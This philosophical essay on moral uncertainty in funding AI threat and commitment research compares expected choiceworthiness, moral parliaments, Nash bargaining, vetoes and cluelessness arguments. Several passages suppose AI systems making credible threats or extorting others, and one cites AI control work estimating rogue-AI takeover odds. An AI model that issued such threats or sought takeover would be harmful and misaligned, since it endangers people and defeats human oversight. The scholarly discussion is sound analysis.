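The simplest rule is to act on whichever view is most likely to be right. Under this favorite-theory rule, the funder follows total utilitarianism and spends everything on commitment theory, even though people with two of the other views expect that research to do harm. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) points out that the result also depends on how one counts views. If the funder split total utilitarianism into two versions with 20 percent each, the person-affecting view would become the favorite with 25 percent, and the money would go to pandemic preparedness.

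A funder could instead choose the project that is most likely to be best. Commitment theory is best on the total utilitarian view, which has 40 percent of the funder's credence. Pandemic preparedness is best on the person-affecting and rights-based views, which together also have 40 percent, so the two projects tie. The result no longer depends on how the funder counts views, but the rule ignores how much is at stake. The result would be the same if the suffering-focused view scored commitment theory at −600 instead of −6.

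In approval voting, each view supports every project that it scores above zero. Pandemic preparedness wins with 80 percent support, just ahead of defusing threats with 75 percent. This method favors projects that offend few people, but it can give too much weight to small differences near zero. If the person-affecting view gave defusing threats a score of 0.1 instead of 0, that project would win with 100 percent support.

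Expected choiceworthiness takes account of both credences and stakes. The funder multiplies each score by the credence in that view and adds up the results:

- Open commitment theory: (0.4 × 4) − (0.2 × 6) − (0.15 × 2) = 1.6 − 1.2 − 0.3 = 0.1
- Defusing threats: (0.4 × 3) + (0.2 × 5) + (0.15 × 1) = 1.2 + 1 + 0.15 = 2.35
- Bargaining benchmark: −(0.4 × 2) − (0.2 × 1) + (0.25 × 2) = −0.8 − 0.2 + 0.5 = −0.5
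- Pandemic preparedness: (0.4 × 2) + (0.25 × 3) + (0.15 × 2) = 0.8 + 0.75 + 0.3 = 1.85

Defusing threats wins, even though only the suffering-focused view ranks it first. Newberry and Ord treat expected choiceworthiness as the main rival to their own proposal. Defenders of expected choiceworthiness like it partly because people already weigh outcomes by their probability when they are uncertain about facts.

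### When moral views share no scale

These sums make sense only if one point means the same on every view. Suppose the funder multiplies all the suffering-focused scores by ten because extreme suffering is so bad. Defusing threats rises to 11.35 and commitment theory falls from 0.1 to −10.7. If the funder halved the suffering-focused scores instead, defusing threats would tie with pandemic preparedness at 1.85. The forecast, the credences and the suffering-focused ranking of the projects are the same in all three cases.

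Philosophers don't agree on how to set these exchange rates, and some doubt that such rates exist. A rights-based view may simply forbid an act, and it's unclear how many points of well-being a prohibition is worth. The problem is worse with views that claim enormous stakes. If the funder gave 1 percent credence to a view that scored defusing threats at −1,000, that view alone would subtract 10 from the project's expected score, a problem philosophers call fanaticism.

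One response is to give every view an equal range by rescaling its scores so that its worst project gets 0 and its best gets 1. Pandemic preparedness then wins with about 0.78, and defusing threats gets 0.65. But this result depends on including the benchmark, which is never the right choice because every view scores it below pandemic preparedness. If the funder leaves it out and rescales the scores for the other three projects, defusing threats wins by 0.513 to 0.509.

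Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, illustrate the same difficulty with an absurd grant application to inject rats with randomly selected chemicals. They suggest excluding any project that is worse than some single alternative on every view before measuring each view's range. That would exclude the benchmark here, but it would leave a margin of less than 0.004, far too small to rely on when the scores are guesses.

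### A parliament of delegates

Newberry and Ord avoid comparing scales by imagining a negotiation. Nick Bostrom first suggested the idea in 2006. In their preferred version, a moral parliament works like this:

1. Each view gets delegates in proportion to the funder's credence in it, so a parliament of 100 would have 40 total utilitarians.
2. The delegates negotiate. They can trade votes on one decision for votes on another, or propose a compromise.
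3. They vote, believing that each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes.
4. The funder then simply adopts the option with the most votes.

The delegates' false belief in the third step gives small groups something to bargain with. Under ordinary majority rule, a view with 51 percent of the votes could ignore everyone else. If delegates think every vote adds to an option's chance of winning, even a large majority has a reason to make concessions to a minority. The last step keeps an option with very little support from winning by luck.

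If the delegates considered only the four projects, no deal would be better than the lottery for all of them. Commitment theory and pandemic preparedness would get 40 votes each, and defusing threats would get 20. A second decision could change this. Suppose it is between two other projects, one worth 4 to the total utilitarians and the other worth 5 to the suffering-focused delegates, and neither side cares about the other's project. The suffering-focused delegates offer the total utilitarians their 20 votes on the second decision. They lose 1 on average by doing so, and the total utilitarians gain 0.8. In return, the total utilitarians move their 40 votes from commitment theory to defusing threats, which loses them 0.4 and gains the suffering-focused delegates 4.4. Both sides are better off overall, and defusing threats wins with 60 votes.

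A funder who considers one grant at a time would miss this trade. Newberry and Ord concede that separate decisions can add up to a result that is worse, on every view, than another the parliament could have reached. Deciding everything at once would solve the problem, but nobody could work out what the delegates would agree to. A funder might reasonably compromise by putting a whole year's grants before the parliament together.

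### Dividing the budget and bargaining over it

Money is easier to divide than votes. *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, by Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, starts from the common intuition that a donor with 20 percent credence in a view should spend 20 percent of the money as that view recommends. In the example, 40 percent would go to commitment theory and 20 percent to defusing threats. The person-affecting and rights-based views both favor pandemic preparedness, so it would get their combined 40 percent.

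Simply dividing money between opposing views can waste it. Kaczmarek and colleagues describe a donor torn between a view on which it is good to create happy people and one on which creating people is gravely wrong. If the donor gives half the money to a fertility charity and half to a contraception charity, the two grants cancel out. On both views, malaria nets would be better than nothing, so the views' representatives should agree to buy them. A funder could make the same mistake by paying one team to spread commitment techniques and another to limit the damage.

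Kaczmarek and colleagues therefore let the representatives bargain, starting from the proportional split. They use a formula by the mathematician John Nash, and Greaves and Cotton-Barratt use a version that weights each view by its credence. If *u*ᵢ is how good a set of grants is on view *i*, *d*ᵢ is how good the outcome would be without a deal, and *p*ᵢ is the credence in the view, the bargainers choose the grants that maximize

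(*u*₁ − *d*₁)^*p*₁ × (*u*₂ − *d*₂)^*p*₂ × … ,

and they consider only grants that leave every view at least as well off as having no deal. Multiplying all the suffering-focused scores by ten multiplies the whole product by a constant, so the same grants still win. The formula therefore needs no exchange rate between views.

It does need an outcome for when talks fail, which bargaining theorists call the disagreement point. The table compares two choices, assuming that half the money does half as much good.

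| If talks fail | Resulting grants | Total utilitarian | Suffering-focused | Person-affecting | Rights-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each view spends its own share | 40% commitment theory, 20% defusing threats, 40% pandemic preparedness | 3.0 | −1.4 | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| The funder makes no grants | 48% defusing threats, 52% pandemic preparedness | 2.5 | 2.4 | 1.6 | 1.5 |

In the first row, the representatives never reach a deal, because the total utilitarians already get 3.0 and any other division would leave at least one of the four worse off. The suffering-focused side therefore ends up with −1.4, worse than if the funder had kept the money. In the second row, all the representatives need a deal, and none of them agrees to fund commitment theory.

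Kaczmarek and colleagues compare their starting point to property rights in a market, where people may spend what they own as they like. The comparison seems weak for research that could harm others, because property owners may not do whatever they like to their neighbors. Starting from no grants seems fairer for such research, though this also favors anyone who is content for the funder to do nothing.

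Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively prefer expected choiceworthiness to bargaining. One of their reasons is that the Nash formula can explain why people split their donations only if a split counts as no better than a weighted coin toss for the whole budget. Few donors who like to split would be equally happy with the coin toss.

Some decisions can't be split, such as whether to publish a proof of commitment. Kaczmarek and colleagues suggest giving each view a lottery ticket for the decision and letting the ticket holders make deals before the draw. The holders might agree on a middle course, such as telling developers privately. If they can't agree, the funder could either hold the draw or take whichever option had the best chance of winning. The three philosophers disagree about holding the draw, which one finds plausible and another finds wildly unattractive.

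### How much the method matters in practice

The research group Rethink Priorities has built an online moral parliament that lets users apply several of these methods to 19 hypothetical charitable projects. Each project has a scale, the value it would probably create if it succeeded and the user cared about everything it did. The tool adjusts this figure for the chances that the project does nothing, succeeds spectacularly or backfires. Some worldviews are also more cautious than others, so a risky project can be acceptable under one worldview but not under another.

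Rethink Priorities used a 2019 survey to model a parliament of the effective altruism community, whose members try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers. Utilitarians made up two-thirds of the delegates, and a quarter of those utilitarians cared only about preventing suffering. The same delegates considered the same nine projects under each decision rule. Under the favorite-theory rule, they strongly favored reducing global catastrophic risks. Expected choiceworthiness divided the money between AI and the welfare of farmed shrimp, while ranked-choice voting gave it all to shrimp welfare. Approval voting, Nash bargaining and proportional division spread the money widely.

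Factual assumptions mattered as much. One project, the Cassandra Fund, would warn the public about existential threats to get safety laws passed. When Rethink Priorities made the project's scale ten times larger, the project did well under expected choiceworthiness and Nash bargaining but still not under approval voting. If it had a 10 percent chance of success and no chance of backfiring, it ranked first under about half the worldviews, even at a fairly modest scale. A funder who overlooks how a project could go wrong can therefore get a strong recommendation for it, even from a parliament with many different moral views.

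Rethink Priorities' *A Moral Parliament Tool for Distributing Movement Building Resources* adapts the tool to a question of strategy, using worldviews that differ mainly in their aims and their tolerance for backfire risk. Rethink Priorities presents it as a template and does not endorse the numbers, because it has no reliable data on how well the projects work. Research on threats also lacks such data. Moral views differ on how bad extra concessions are, so a funder would have to enter each effect of the research separately instead of using a single figure for backfire.

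### Why one large funder divides its money

Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder called Open Philanthropy until 2025, divides money among worldviews without a formula. Its *Worldview Diversification* lists four: global health and wellbeing, global catastrophic risks, scientific and technological progress, and a worldview that includes animals. Each combines moral judgments with beliefs about evidence and about how change happens.

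Coefficient Giving divides its money mainly because there may be no common scale for comparing these worldviews. It admits that this position is controversial and that, as a result, it won't maximize its impact by any single standard. It funds each worldview according to how credible it finds that worldview overall.

It also argues that diversifying can make sense even with a common scale, because the best opportunities run out. In the example, defusing threats has an expected score of 2.35 and pandemic preparedness has 1.85. Once extra money for defusing threats does about 21 percent less good than the first grants, the next grant should go to pandemic preparedness. That could happen quickly in a field with a handful of researchers. Coefficient Giving adds that working in several areas makes it easier to change direction, apply lessons from one area to another, and attract staff with different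 values.

Coefficient Giving also takes seriously the opposing argument that a donor who knew which worldview was best should put everything into it, and that philanthropists can reasonably take more risks than investors. Its policy is meant for very large budgets, and it thinks smaller donors, and those with firmer convictions, can sensibly focus on one area.

The policy gives little guidance on research into threats. Such research would presumably count as work on catastrophic risks, but total utilitarians and suffering-focused donors disagree about it even within that category. None of Coefficient Giving's stated reasons addresses a grant that looks good on one worldview and harmful on another. Dividing the budget limits how much such a grant gets, but people who expect the grant to do harm may want the right to stop it.

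### Adding a veto

Suppose the funder adds a rule that any delegate whose view has at least 10 percent credence can block a project they expect to do net harm. The suffering-focused and rights-based delegates block commitment theory. The total utilitarian and suffering-focused delegates block the benchmark. Pandemic preparedness and defusing threats can still be funded.

The veto rules out little of value in this example, because the blocked projects had expected scores of 0.1 and −0.5. It also reduces the disagreement between methods, since the favorite-theory rule now selects defusing threats, as expected choiceworthiness does. Approval voting still selects pandemic preparedness.

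But the veto depends only on whether a score is below zero. The suffering-focused score for pandemic preparedness is exactly 0, and some people with that view worry that a surviving civilization will spread suffering into space. If they lowered the score to −0.1, they would block a project supported by delegates holding 80 percent of the seats.

A stricter veto would let a view's delegates block any project that they think has at least, say, a 10 percent chance of doing harm, even if they expect it to do good on average. Suppose the suffering-focused delegates see an 80 percent chance that defusing threats is worth 7 and a 20 percent chance that it is worth −3 because developers respond by building bolder agents. The average is still 5, but the stricter veto blocks the project. Their 0 for pandemic preparedness could also be an average, with 4 and −4 equally likely. The stricter veto would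 then block every project, including the one with the best expected score.

Adding views makes this bias toward inaction worse. If each view had an independent 30 percent chance of objecting to a project, 24 percent of projects would pass with four views and only 6 percent with eight. The unilateralist's curse has the same effect when any one of ten researchers can block publication. Under the stricter veto, refusing a grant also counts as free of risk, even though threats that the research would have defused may then go ahead.

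### Whether anyone has proposed such a veto

Neither Newberry and Ord's parliament nor Rethink Priorities' tool gives individual views a veto. The Nash formula has an effect similar to a veto, because no view may end up worse off than if talks had failed. If failed talks would mean no grants, a view's delegates can reject any set of grants that totals below zero on that view. This is weaker than a veto on individual projects, because gains from one project can offset losses from another. If a fifth of the budget went to commitment theory and two-fifths to defusing threats, the suffering-focused total would be −1.2 + 2 = 0.8, so those delegates could not reject the grants.

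Many liberal political philosophers defend something closer to a veto. They think a government may enforce a law only if it can justify the law to every reasonable person. Barrett and Schmidt (2024) conclude in *Moral Uncertainty and Public Justification* that uncertainty about morality supports a strong presumption against laws that some reasonable people reject, though governments can override it when the moral stakes are high.

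Barrett and Schmidt also discuss the worry that every law would leave someone unsatisfied. One way to avoid this is to be stricter about who counts as reasonable. Another is to ask only whether people would find a law better than having none. A funder could adopt the second by asking whether the year's grants, taken together, are better than no grants according to each view. The analogy is limited because a grant doesn't coerce anyone. But research that makes threats more credible could lead to coercion of people who had no say in it, so a presumption against such research seems reasonable.

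### Small views and strategic objections

Requiring a minimum credence for a veto keeps extreme views with very little credence from blocking everything. This is an advantage over expected choiceworthiness, under which a view with 1 percent credence can outweigh all the others. But the cutoff could also let a view with 11 percent credence block a project over a trivial harm, while a view with 9 percent could not block a catastrophe. How the funder counts views matters here too. If the funder split the suffering-focused view into three versions with less than 7 percent each, none of them would have a veto.

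The funder can solve the counting problem by adding up the credences of all the views that expect harm and blocking a project when the total reaches, say, 25 percent. The total is 35 percent for commitment theory and 60 percent for the benchmark, so both are still blocked. Pandemic preparedness would no longer be blocked by a suffering-focused score of −0.1, because 20 percent is below the threshold.

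Vetoes also give delegates a reason to make threats. The suffering-focused delegates lose nothing if pandemic preparedness gets no money, so they could exaggerate its harms and threaten to block it unless the others give them a larger share of the budget. In an imaginary parliament, the funder can assume that the delegates are honest, but real committee members have careers and projects of their own. Newberry and Ord note that under most voting systems, people can gain by misrepresenting their preferences. A committee could make bluffing harder by requiring anyone who objects to name the harmful result and explain it with a forecast that others can check.

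### Alternatives to blocking a project

Redesigning a project often seems better than blocking it. Suppose the researchers dropped the general theory of commitment and published only reasons to avoid hasty commitments. The scores might change from 4, −6, 0 and −2 to 2, 1, 0 and 0. Total utilitarians would lose half the benefit, but the expected score would rise from 0.1 to 1, and nobody would have grounds for a veto. This makes a veto more useful for sending a proposal back for changes than for rejecting it outright.

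The funder could also compensate people whose moral views count against commitment theory by funding work on defusing threats alongside it. Each dollar spent on commitment theory would need $1.20 of this work to bring the suffering-focused total back to zero, and $2 to bring the rights-based total back to zero. Spending $2 on defusing threats for every $1 on commitment theory has an expected score of 1.6, lower than the 2.35 for spending everything on defusing threats. Compensation therefore makes commitment theory acceptable, but not the best use of the money. People with rights-based views may also reject compensation if the people who benefit aren't the ones who would be harmed.

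A proportional discount would reduce each grant by the combined credence in the views on which it is expected to do harm. Commitment theory would lose 35 percent of its grant and the benchmark 60 percent. This rule is softer than a veto, but it works badly for research on threats. A smaller grant for the benchmark would still do harm on average, though less. And if a team publishes a dangerous technique, its smaller budget doesn't make the technique less harmful.

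Counting expected harms more heavily than expected benefits in the scores would make more sense than discounting the grants. On the original scale, the benefits of commitment theory add up to 1.6 and the harms to 1.5, so a funder who gave harms just 7 percent more weight would turn it down. Defusing threats and pandemic preparedness would keep their scores, since neither is expected to do net harm under any of the views. The funder would still need a common scale for all the views and a reason to treat harms differently.

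### A limit that two sides negotiated

In 2019, organizations with different moral views negotiated a limit of this kind, on how to write about bleak futures. The Effective Altruism Foundation, a charity focused on s-risks that later became the Center on Long-Term Risk, negotiated with Nick Beckstead, who then worked at the Open Philanthropy Project (now Coefficient Giving). Each side wrote guidelines for its own community, with the other side's concerns in mind.

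Vollmer, Torges and colleagues (2019), in *EAF's Guidelines for Discussing Astronomical Stakes*, asked people who focus on suffering to consider whether a reader might conclude from their writing that causing human extinction was a good idea. They recommended writing about practical ways to reduce s-risks rather than about how bad the future could be. They also asked writers to present the best opposing arguments and to be careful with graphic descriptions of suffering. They made these recommendations partly to avoid doing harm by other people's moral standards as well as their own, and partly because they expected cooperation to bring joint research retreats and better access to large donors.

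In the other document, *Guidelines for Discussing Longtermism and Existential Risks*, Beckstead asked people who want a large and flourishing future to acknowledge that it might contain terrible suffering even if humanity survives. Beckstead also asked them to point out when their arguments assume that creating happy people is very valuable. Open Philanthropy, the career advice group 80,000 Hours and several other organizations endorsed this document. Both sets of guidelines put honesty before cooperation when the two conflict, and both rejected violence in the name of doing good.

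This arrangement was closer to a trade than a veto. People kept their moral views and could still publish, but each side accepted limits that mattered more to the other side than to itself. At the end of 2019, the Effective Altruism Foundation reported that Open Philanthropy had awarded it $1 million over two years. The foundation expected the guidelines to increase major funders' interest in s-risks and cited this grant as an example.

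The grant makes the agreement look useful but also raises the question of how freely the smaller side agreed. The philosopher Simon Knutsson, whose website hosts both documents, had already complained that some people in this part of the effective altruism community sought influence in opaque ways that corrupted research and writing (Knutsson 2019). The Effective Altruism Foundation admitted that it should have asked for feedback more systematically and published the guidelines sooner.

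Researchers and funders could negotiate similar limits for work on threats. People who want to develop commitment theory could agree to an outside review before publishing a working method, and in return suffering-focused donors could agree not to oppose the rest of their research. The 2019 experience suggests that the negotiators should publish the terms from the start and consult the researchers who would have to follow them. They would also need a way to check compliance, because the 2019 guidelines relied on encouragement and there is little evidence of how much they changed what people wrote.

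## Acting when the harm cannot be estimated: duties, precaution and deep uncertainty

Funders can only negotiate over harms they can forecast, and most methods for combining moral views allow a large enough benefit to outweigh a harm. Many people instead accept a harm-avoidance constraint, a moral rule against causing harm that greater benefits do not automatically override. Others doubt that anyone can forecast the effects of research on threats well enough to say whether it does more harm than good.

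### Would the funder be doing the harm?

In *The Paralysis Argument*, MacAskill and Mogensen (2019) base the usual constraint against doing harm on two principles. Under the doctrine of doing and allowing, the reasons against doing harm are stronger than the reasons against letting an equal harm happen. Under the harm-benefit asymmetry, the reasons against harming people are stronger than the reasons for benefiting people by the same amount.

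The second principle is needed because one act can save some people and harm another. In an example from the philosopher Philippa Foot, a driver is hurrying to save five people from the incoming tide, but someone on the only road can't get out of the way in time. Most people think the driver must not run that person over, even though the five will otherwise die.

A grant for research on threats can have the same structure. Suppose a funder is considering paying for a working method that lets one AI system prove a commitment to another. The funder thinks the method has a 6 percent chance of preventing an executed threat and a 2 percent chance of causing one that wouldn't otherwise have happened. The people it harms may not be the ones it would have saved. If the funder refuses, it may allow a harm but doesn't cause one.

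However, the grant would hurt somebody only if a researcher published the method, a developer built it into an AI system, and the system made the threat. The philosopher Warren Quinn suggested that the doctrine might not cover harms that are remote from our actions and more directly traceable to someone else's wrongdoing.

MacAskill and Mogensen reject this using the example of an arms trader. The trader could sell weapons to a brutal dictator, who will use them to murder civilians. If the trader refuses, the dictator will buy the same weapons from a competitor. Most people think the trader should still refuse.

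This is a problem for one defense of the field, that AI systems will learn to make credible commitments with or without this research. If only consequences matter, the defense works to the extent that this prediction is true. But if the arms trader can't excuse the sale by pointing to competitors, a funder with a constraint against causing harm can't excuse a grant by pointing to other researchers.

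But the trader knows what the customer intends. Many people who want to prove their commitments will be trying to secure peace agreements, so the funder is more like someone selling steel to a country that might build bridges or tanks.

Intentions may matter too. According to the doctrine of double effect, a harm that one intends, as an end or as a means, is harder to justify than a harm that one only foresees. A funder who wants to prevent conflict doesn't intend any threats to be carried out, so the doctrine requires only that the expected benefits outweigh the foreseen harm. The doctrine would set a higher bar for a project to help a "good" AI system deter others with threats, because the system would have to be ready to harm others deliberately.

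The constraint therefore applies most clearly when a funder can foresee that others will use a particular result, such as a list of the threats that work on a certain AI model, to do harm. It applies more weakly to a general method of proving commitments, and very weakly to advice against making hasty ones.

### A ban, a threshold and a heavier weight

People who accept a constraint still have to decide what to do about harms that might not happen. The table applies three kinds of rule to the grant with a 6 percent chance of preventing an executed threat and a 2 percent chance of causing one.

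| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Never risk causing an executed threat | Refuse |
| Ignore chances of harm below 5 percent | Fund |
| Ignore chances of harm below 1 percent | Refuse |
| Count harm twice as heavily as benefit | 6 − (2 × 2) = +2, so fund |
| Count harm four times as heavily as benefit | 6 − (4 × 2) = −2, so refuse |

An absolute ban on risking harm is too strict to use, because almost any grant has some chance of hurting someone. Banning only actions that are sure to cause harm would be too weak, because the ban would never apply to research like this.

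A fixed probability threshold fails for a different reason, which is that it ignores the size of the harm. MacAskill and Mogensen imagine a button that gives you a modest benefit but might kill one person, with a probability just below the threshold. Just before pressing it, you learn that it might instead kill a million people, with the same probability. Surely you should reconsider, but the threshold rule gives the same answer in both cases. A funder could also get around the rule by dividing up a program. Ten independent grants, each with a 2 percent chance of harm, would all pass a 5 percent threshold, though the chance that at least one does harm is about 18 percent.

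Weighting harm more heavily avoids both problems, because the result depends on the size of the harm as well as its probability. MacAskill and Mogensen use a method of this kind from the philosopher Seth Lazar. They rank the possible outcomes with the extra moral weight of harm already included, then average them by probability.

The funder must still choose how much weight to give harm relative to benefit. In this example, funding is right if harm counts less than three times as much as benefit. If the chance of harm were 4 percent instead of 2, the limit would fall to one and a half times, so the rule is only as reliable as the probabilities used in it.

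### The paralysis argument

MacAskill and Mogensen argue that a constraint of this kind would forbid almost everything once we consider the distant effects of what we do. Their example is driving to the supermarket:

1. The drive slightly delays other people. If one of them conceives a child that day, a difference of milliseconds can change which sperm fertilizes the egg, and so who is born.
2. Whatever that person and their descendants do is partly a result of the drive. Over the centuries, they will cause some deaths and prevent others, and the driver has no reason to expect more of one than of the other.
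3. Causing a death counts for more than preventing one, so these distant effects are a reason against driving.
4. They involve far more people than the groceries do, so this reason outweighs the benefits of the trip.

If the trip caused 1,000 deaths and prevented 1,000 others, and the deaths it caused counted double, the balance would be −1,000. Someone who stays at home merely allows whatever happens. It seems to follow that we should do as little as possible. MacAskill and Mogensen consider this conclusion absurd and offer the argument as a reason to doubt the usual constraints.

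The most natural reply is that effects nobody could foresee don't count, and the philosopher James Lenman holds a similar view. But this view has to separate foreseeable effects from unforeseeable ones, and if it does so with a fixed probability threshold, the button example counts against it.

Another reply is that nobody has grounds to complain, because the drive was as likely to help any person as to harm them. MacAskill and Mogensen answer with an example from Frances Kamm. A town could buy an ambulance that automatically runs over a pedestrian whenever this is necessary to save a larger number of patients on board. Everyone in the town might be safer with the ambulance, but it still seems wrong to use it. A funder who argued that commitment research makes everyone safer on average would face the same objection.

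The doctrine of double effect offers a less radical solution. *The Paralysis of Deontology?* (2021) credits David O'Brien with suggesting that constraints might cover only harms that we intend or use as a means. The trip would then be permissible, because the driver intends no deaths. But Foot's driver doesn't intend the walker's death either, and most people who accept constraints want to forbid running over the walker.

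According to the same essay, we may feel differently about the two drivers simply because our intuitions respond to how vivid a victim is, and distant, unknown victims are the least vivid. If so, a funder's lack of unease about future victims of AI threats is no evidence that the constraint leaves them unprotected.

Someone could also accept the constraint but deny that it is strong enough to cause paralysis. Having a child has unforeseeable effects of the same kind, and few people who believe in constraints think having children is wrong. The benefits of most lives may be several times as large as the harms. If they were three times as large, everyday acts would be permissible even if harm counted double.

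MacAskill and Mogensen prefer a more demanding solution. An act intended to improve the very long-term future can have expected benefits large enough to compete with its unforeseeable harms. But most of what people do has no such purpose, so MacAskill and Mogensen conclude that to escape paralysis "your every motion must be at the service of posterity". Research to prevent astronomical suffering might have large enough expected benefits. It's less clear that work to prevent extinction would, because anyone who helps civilization survive also helps bring about all the harms in its future.

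The paralysis argument matters less to a funder than to the driver, because a funder that rejects one grant usually gives the money to another project, which also changes who is born. If unforeseeable harms are equally likely either way, a constraint can favor one grant over another only because of harms the funder can foresee.

### When reasonable estimates point in opposite directions

Nobody has the evidence to justify the precise chances of good and harm used so far for the grant. Suppose reasonable estimates of the chance that it prevents an executed threat range from 4 to 7 percent, and estimates of the chance that it causes one range from 2 to 7 percent. If each executed threat counts as a loss of 100 points, the grant's expected value is anywhere from −3 points (4 − 7) to +5 points (7 − 2).

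Philosophers represent this situation with imprecise probabilities, which use a set of probabilities instead of one. Sometimes the evidence rules out many figures without favoring any of those that remain. A fair coin has a 50 percent chance of landing heads, but if you know only that a coin is badly bent, you may have no good reason to choose 40 percent over 60.

It's tempting to apply a discount for uncertainty, but no particular discount follows from a range of −3 to +5. Cutting the grant in half would change the range to between −1.5 and +2.5, assuming that half the money does half as much, and the sign would be as unclear as before. The funder could instead average the two extremes. If the pessimistic estimate gets weight *w*, the result is

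5(1 − *w*) − 3*w* = 5 − 8*w*.

The grant is worth +1 at a weight of 50 percent and −1 at 75 percent, with the sign changing at 62.5 percent. If nobody can say why the right weight is above or below that figure, taking the average only makes an arbitrary choice harder to see.

The maximality rule excludes an option only if some alternative is better on every reasonable estimate. Under it, the funder may either make the grant or refuse it. A more cautious rule would compare the worst cases and reject the grant, since −3 is worse than 0. In *Maximal cluelessness*, Mogensen (2019) argues that many priorities proposed by effective altruists are hard to reconcile with the maximality rule, because the indirect effects of our actions matter so much and are so hard to know.

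A small improvement doesn't settle whether to fund the project. Adding a guaranteed benefit of 1 would move the range to between −2 and +6, which still includes zero. But the funder can often compare two versions of the project, and so may still be able to decide how to run it. If an outside review would add half a point to every estimate, the ranges with and without the review would overlap almost completely, but the reviewed version would be better whichever estimate was right.

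### The argument from unawareness

In his *Challenge of Unawareness* essays (2025), DiGiovanni argues that nearly all attempts to improve the world as a whole face this problem in a severe form. Unawareness means being unable to list all the relevant possibilities, and so to give them probabilities. His argument has roughly four steps:

1. An impartial altruist has to consider all the consequences of an action, including those in the very distant future.
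2. People can describe some possible futures, but only coarsely, for example as "misaligned AI takes over". They have to put everything they haven't thought of into a catch-all.
3. Each description covers worlds of very different value, and evidence doesn't settle how likely each of those worlds is. The catch-all is even harder to evaluate. Each strategy therefore has a wide range of expected values.
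4. One strategy is better than another only if it has the higher expected value on every reasonable way of filling in these gaps. DiGiovanni argues that no strategy passes this test, so altruists should suspend judgment about which is best overall.

He illustrates this with AI control, the study of how to prevent an untrustworthy AI system from doing damage. In one calculation, the work makes a permanent takeover by rogue AI two percentage points less likely and lasting control by benevolent humans one point more likely. If the human future is worth 2.0 in his units and the rogue AI future 0.7, the work has an expected value of +0.0058. If the human future is worth only 0.2, the expected value is −0.0122, so the project lacks what he calls outcome robustness. A second project lacks implementation robustness because its expected value changes from slightly positive to negative if it makes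 a rogue takeover half a point more likely instead of half a point less likely, even though the values of the two futures stay the same.

DiGiovanni argues that we can't ignore the catch-all by assuming that good and bad surprises cancel out, because the considerations people know about are not a random sample. People notice ideas that interest them and hear many of the same ideas from their colleagues. When they discover a new danger, they should probably become more pessimistic about what else they have missed, but it's unclear by how much.

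DiGiovanni quotes an opposing view from the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, who wrote in 2021 that no reasonable set of probabilities would include one on which AI safety work saves as few as one life per $100,000. DiGiovanni thinks this greatly underestimates how easily such work can backfire. His calculations support him only if the pessimistic inputs are reasonable, which is what the two sides disagree about.

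History provides some evidence for his side. Greaves and MacAskill themselves give the example of medieval people who wanted to benefit the distant future and might have tried to spread Christianity by force, without ever considering the value of science. More recently, many animal welfare campaigners thought it was good to persuade people to eat less beef, until they realized that some would eat chicken instead, which means many more animals on farms.

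But people can change their minds without discovering anything new. Critics point out that Bostrom described attention hazards in 2011, and that campaigners had discussed the problem with replacing beef for years. They think people often misjudge dangers they already know about. Defenders of the argument answer that people may have known about these dangers too vaguely to give them proper weight. The disagreement matters because better forecasting could correct people's estimates of risks they have misjudged, but not of risks nobody has thought of.

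*Announcing*, the invitation to a 2026 essay contest about the argument, noted that nobody had yet produced a definitive critique. The contest drew 76 essays. Elliott Thornley won first prize for *Challenging the unawareness argument with third actions and mixed actions*, and Magnus Vinding shared second prize for *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification* (Aldred and Tremlett, 2026, *Results*). The judges, Mogensen, Clifton and DiGiovanni, decided not to award a further prize of up to $50,000 for an outstanding entry.

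Even if DiGiovanni is right, his argument is no reason to single out research on threats, because pandemic preparedness, malaria nets and doing nothing also have unknown effects on the distant future. His argument would remove the impartial case both for and against the research.

DiGiovanni recommends suspending judgment only as far as the impartial good is concerned, so other moral reasons, such as a constraint against foreseeable harm, could still determine what a funder should do. A funder could refuse to pay for a list of effective threats because criminals would probably use it, without claiming to know the refusal's long-term effects.

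### Setting aside what nobody can judge

Bracketing is a way to keep making decisions based on consequences. *Bracketing Cluelessness* (Kollin, Clifton, DiGiovanni et al., 2025) starts from the common intuition that we should set aside the consequences we are clueless about and act on the others. It proposes two versions of bracketing, which can lead to different decisions.

For example, suppose a project would clearly benefit people alive today by 1 point. It would also affect two future populations, but nobody can say how likely each of the two cases is.

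| Who is affected | Case 1 | Case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| People alive today | +1 | +1 |
| Future population A | +3 | −5 |
| Future population B | −5 | +3 |
| Everyone | −1 | −1 |

In bottom-up bracketing, the funder sets aside each beneficiary for whom it is unclear which option is better. That removes both future populations and leaves +1, so the funder supports the project. In top-down bracketing, the funder looks for the largest groups of beneficiaries for which one option is clearly better. Here the largest such group is everyone, with a total of −1, so the funder rejects the project.

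The bottom-up version therefore recommends a project that makes things worse overall in both cases. Kollin and colleagues acknowledge this problem, which they call a violation of statewise dominance. The top-down version avoids it. *Bottom-Up Bracketing* (Impartial Partially, 2026), which shared second prize in the contest, still defends a bottom-up version centered on persons.

The main objection to both versions is that they can rank options in a circle, with A better than B, B better than C, and C better than A. Someone with such rankings might pay a little for each trade and end up back at A with less money. Kollin and colleagues reply that a natural way of extending bracketing to a series of choices prevents this.

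They argue that bracketing favors work with near-term benefits over attempts to improve the distant future. A funder of research on threats could still support a few projects, such as work that protects people from extortion by today's AI agents, if the benefits were clear enough. But the funder would probably have to set aside the artificial minds that might suffer in the distant future, which are the main reason the Center on Long-Term Risk studies threats.

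### Karnofsky and Toner on opposing effects

People who work on AI safety in practice have reached similar doubts without the formal argument. Holden Karnofsky, who helped found Coefficient Giving and later joined Anthropic, expressed such doubts in 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer* (October 2025). The host, Rob Wiblin, asked how confident someone could be that an AI safety project would help, and suggested the odds might be 60 to 40 for some technical work, judged over the next few decades. Karnofsky said of effects on the whole future, "I tend to think it's worse than 51/49".

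Karnofsky's main reason was that reducing one danger can increase another. Techniques that stop AI systems from taking over could help the wrong people take over. A promising line of research could also draw people away from another that would have worked. Karnofsky thinks global health is different because almost everyone in it wants the same thing, whereas AI has organized groups working for opposite outcomes.

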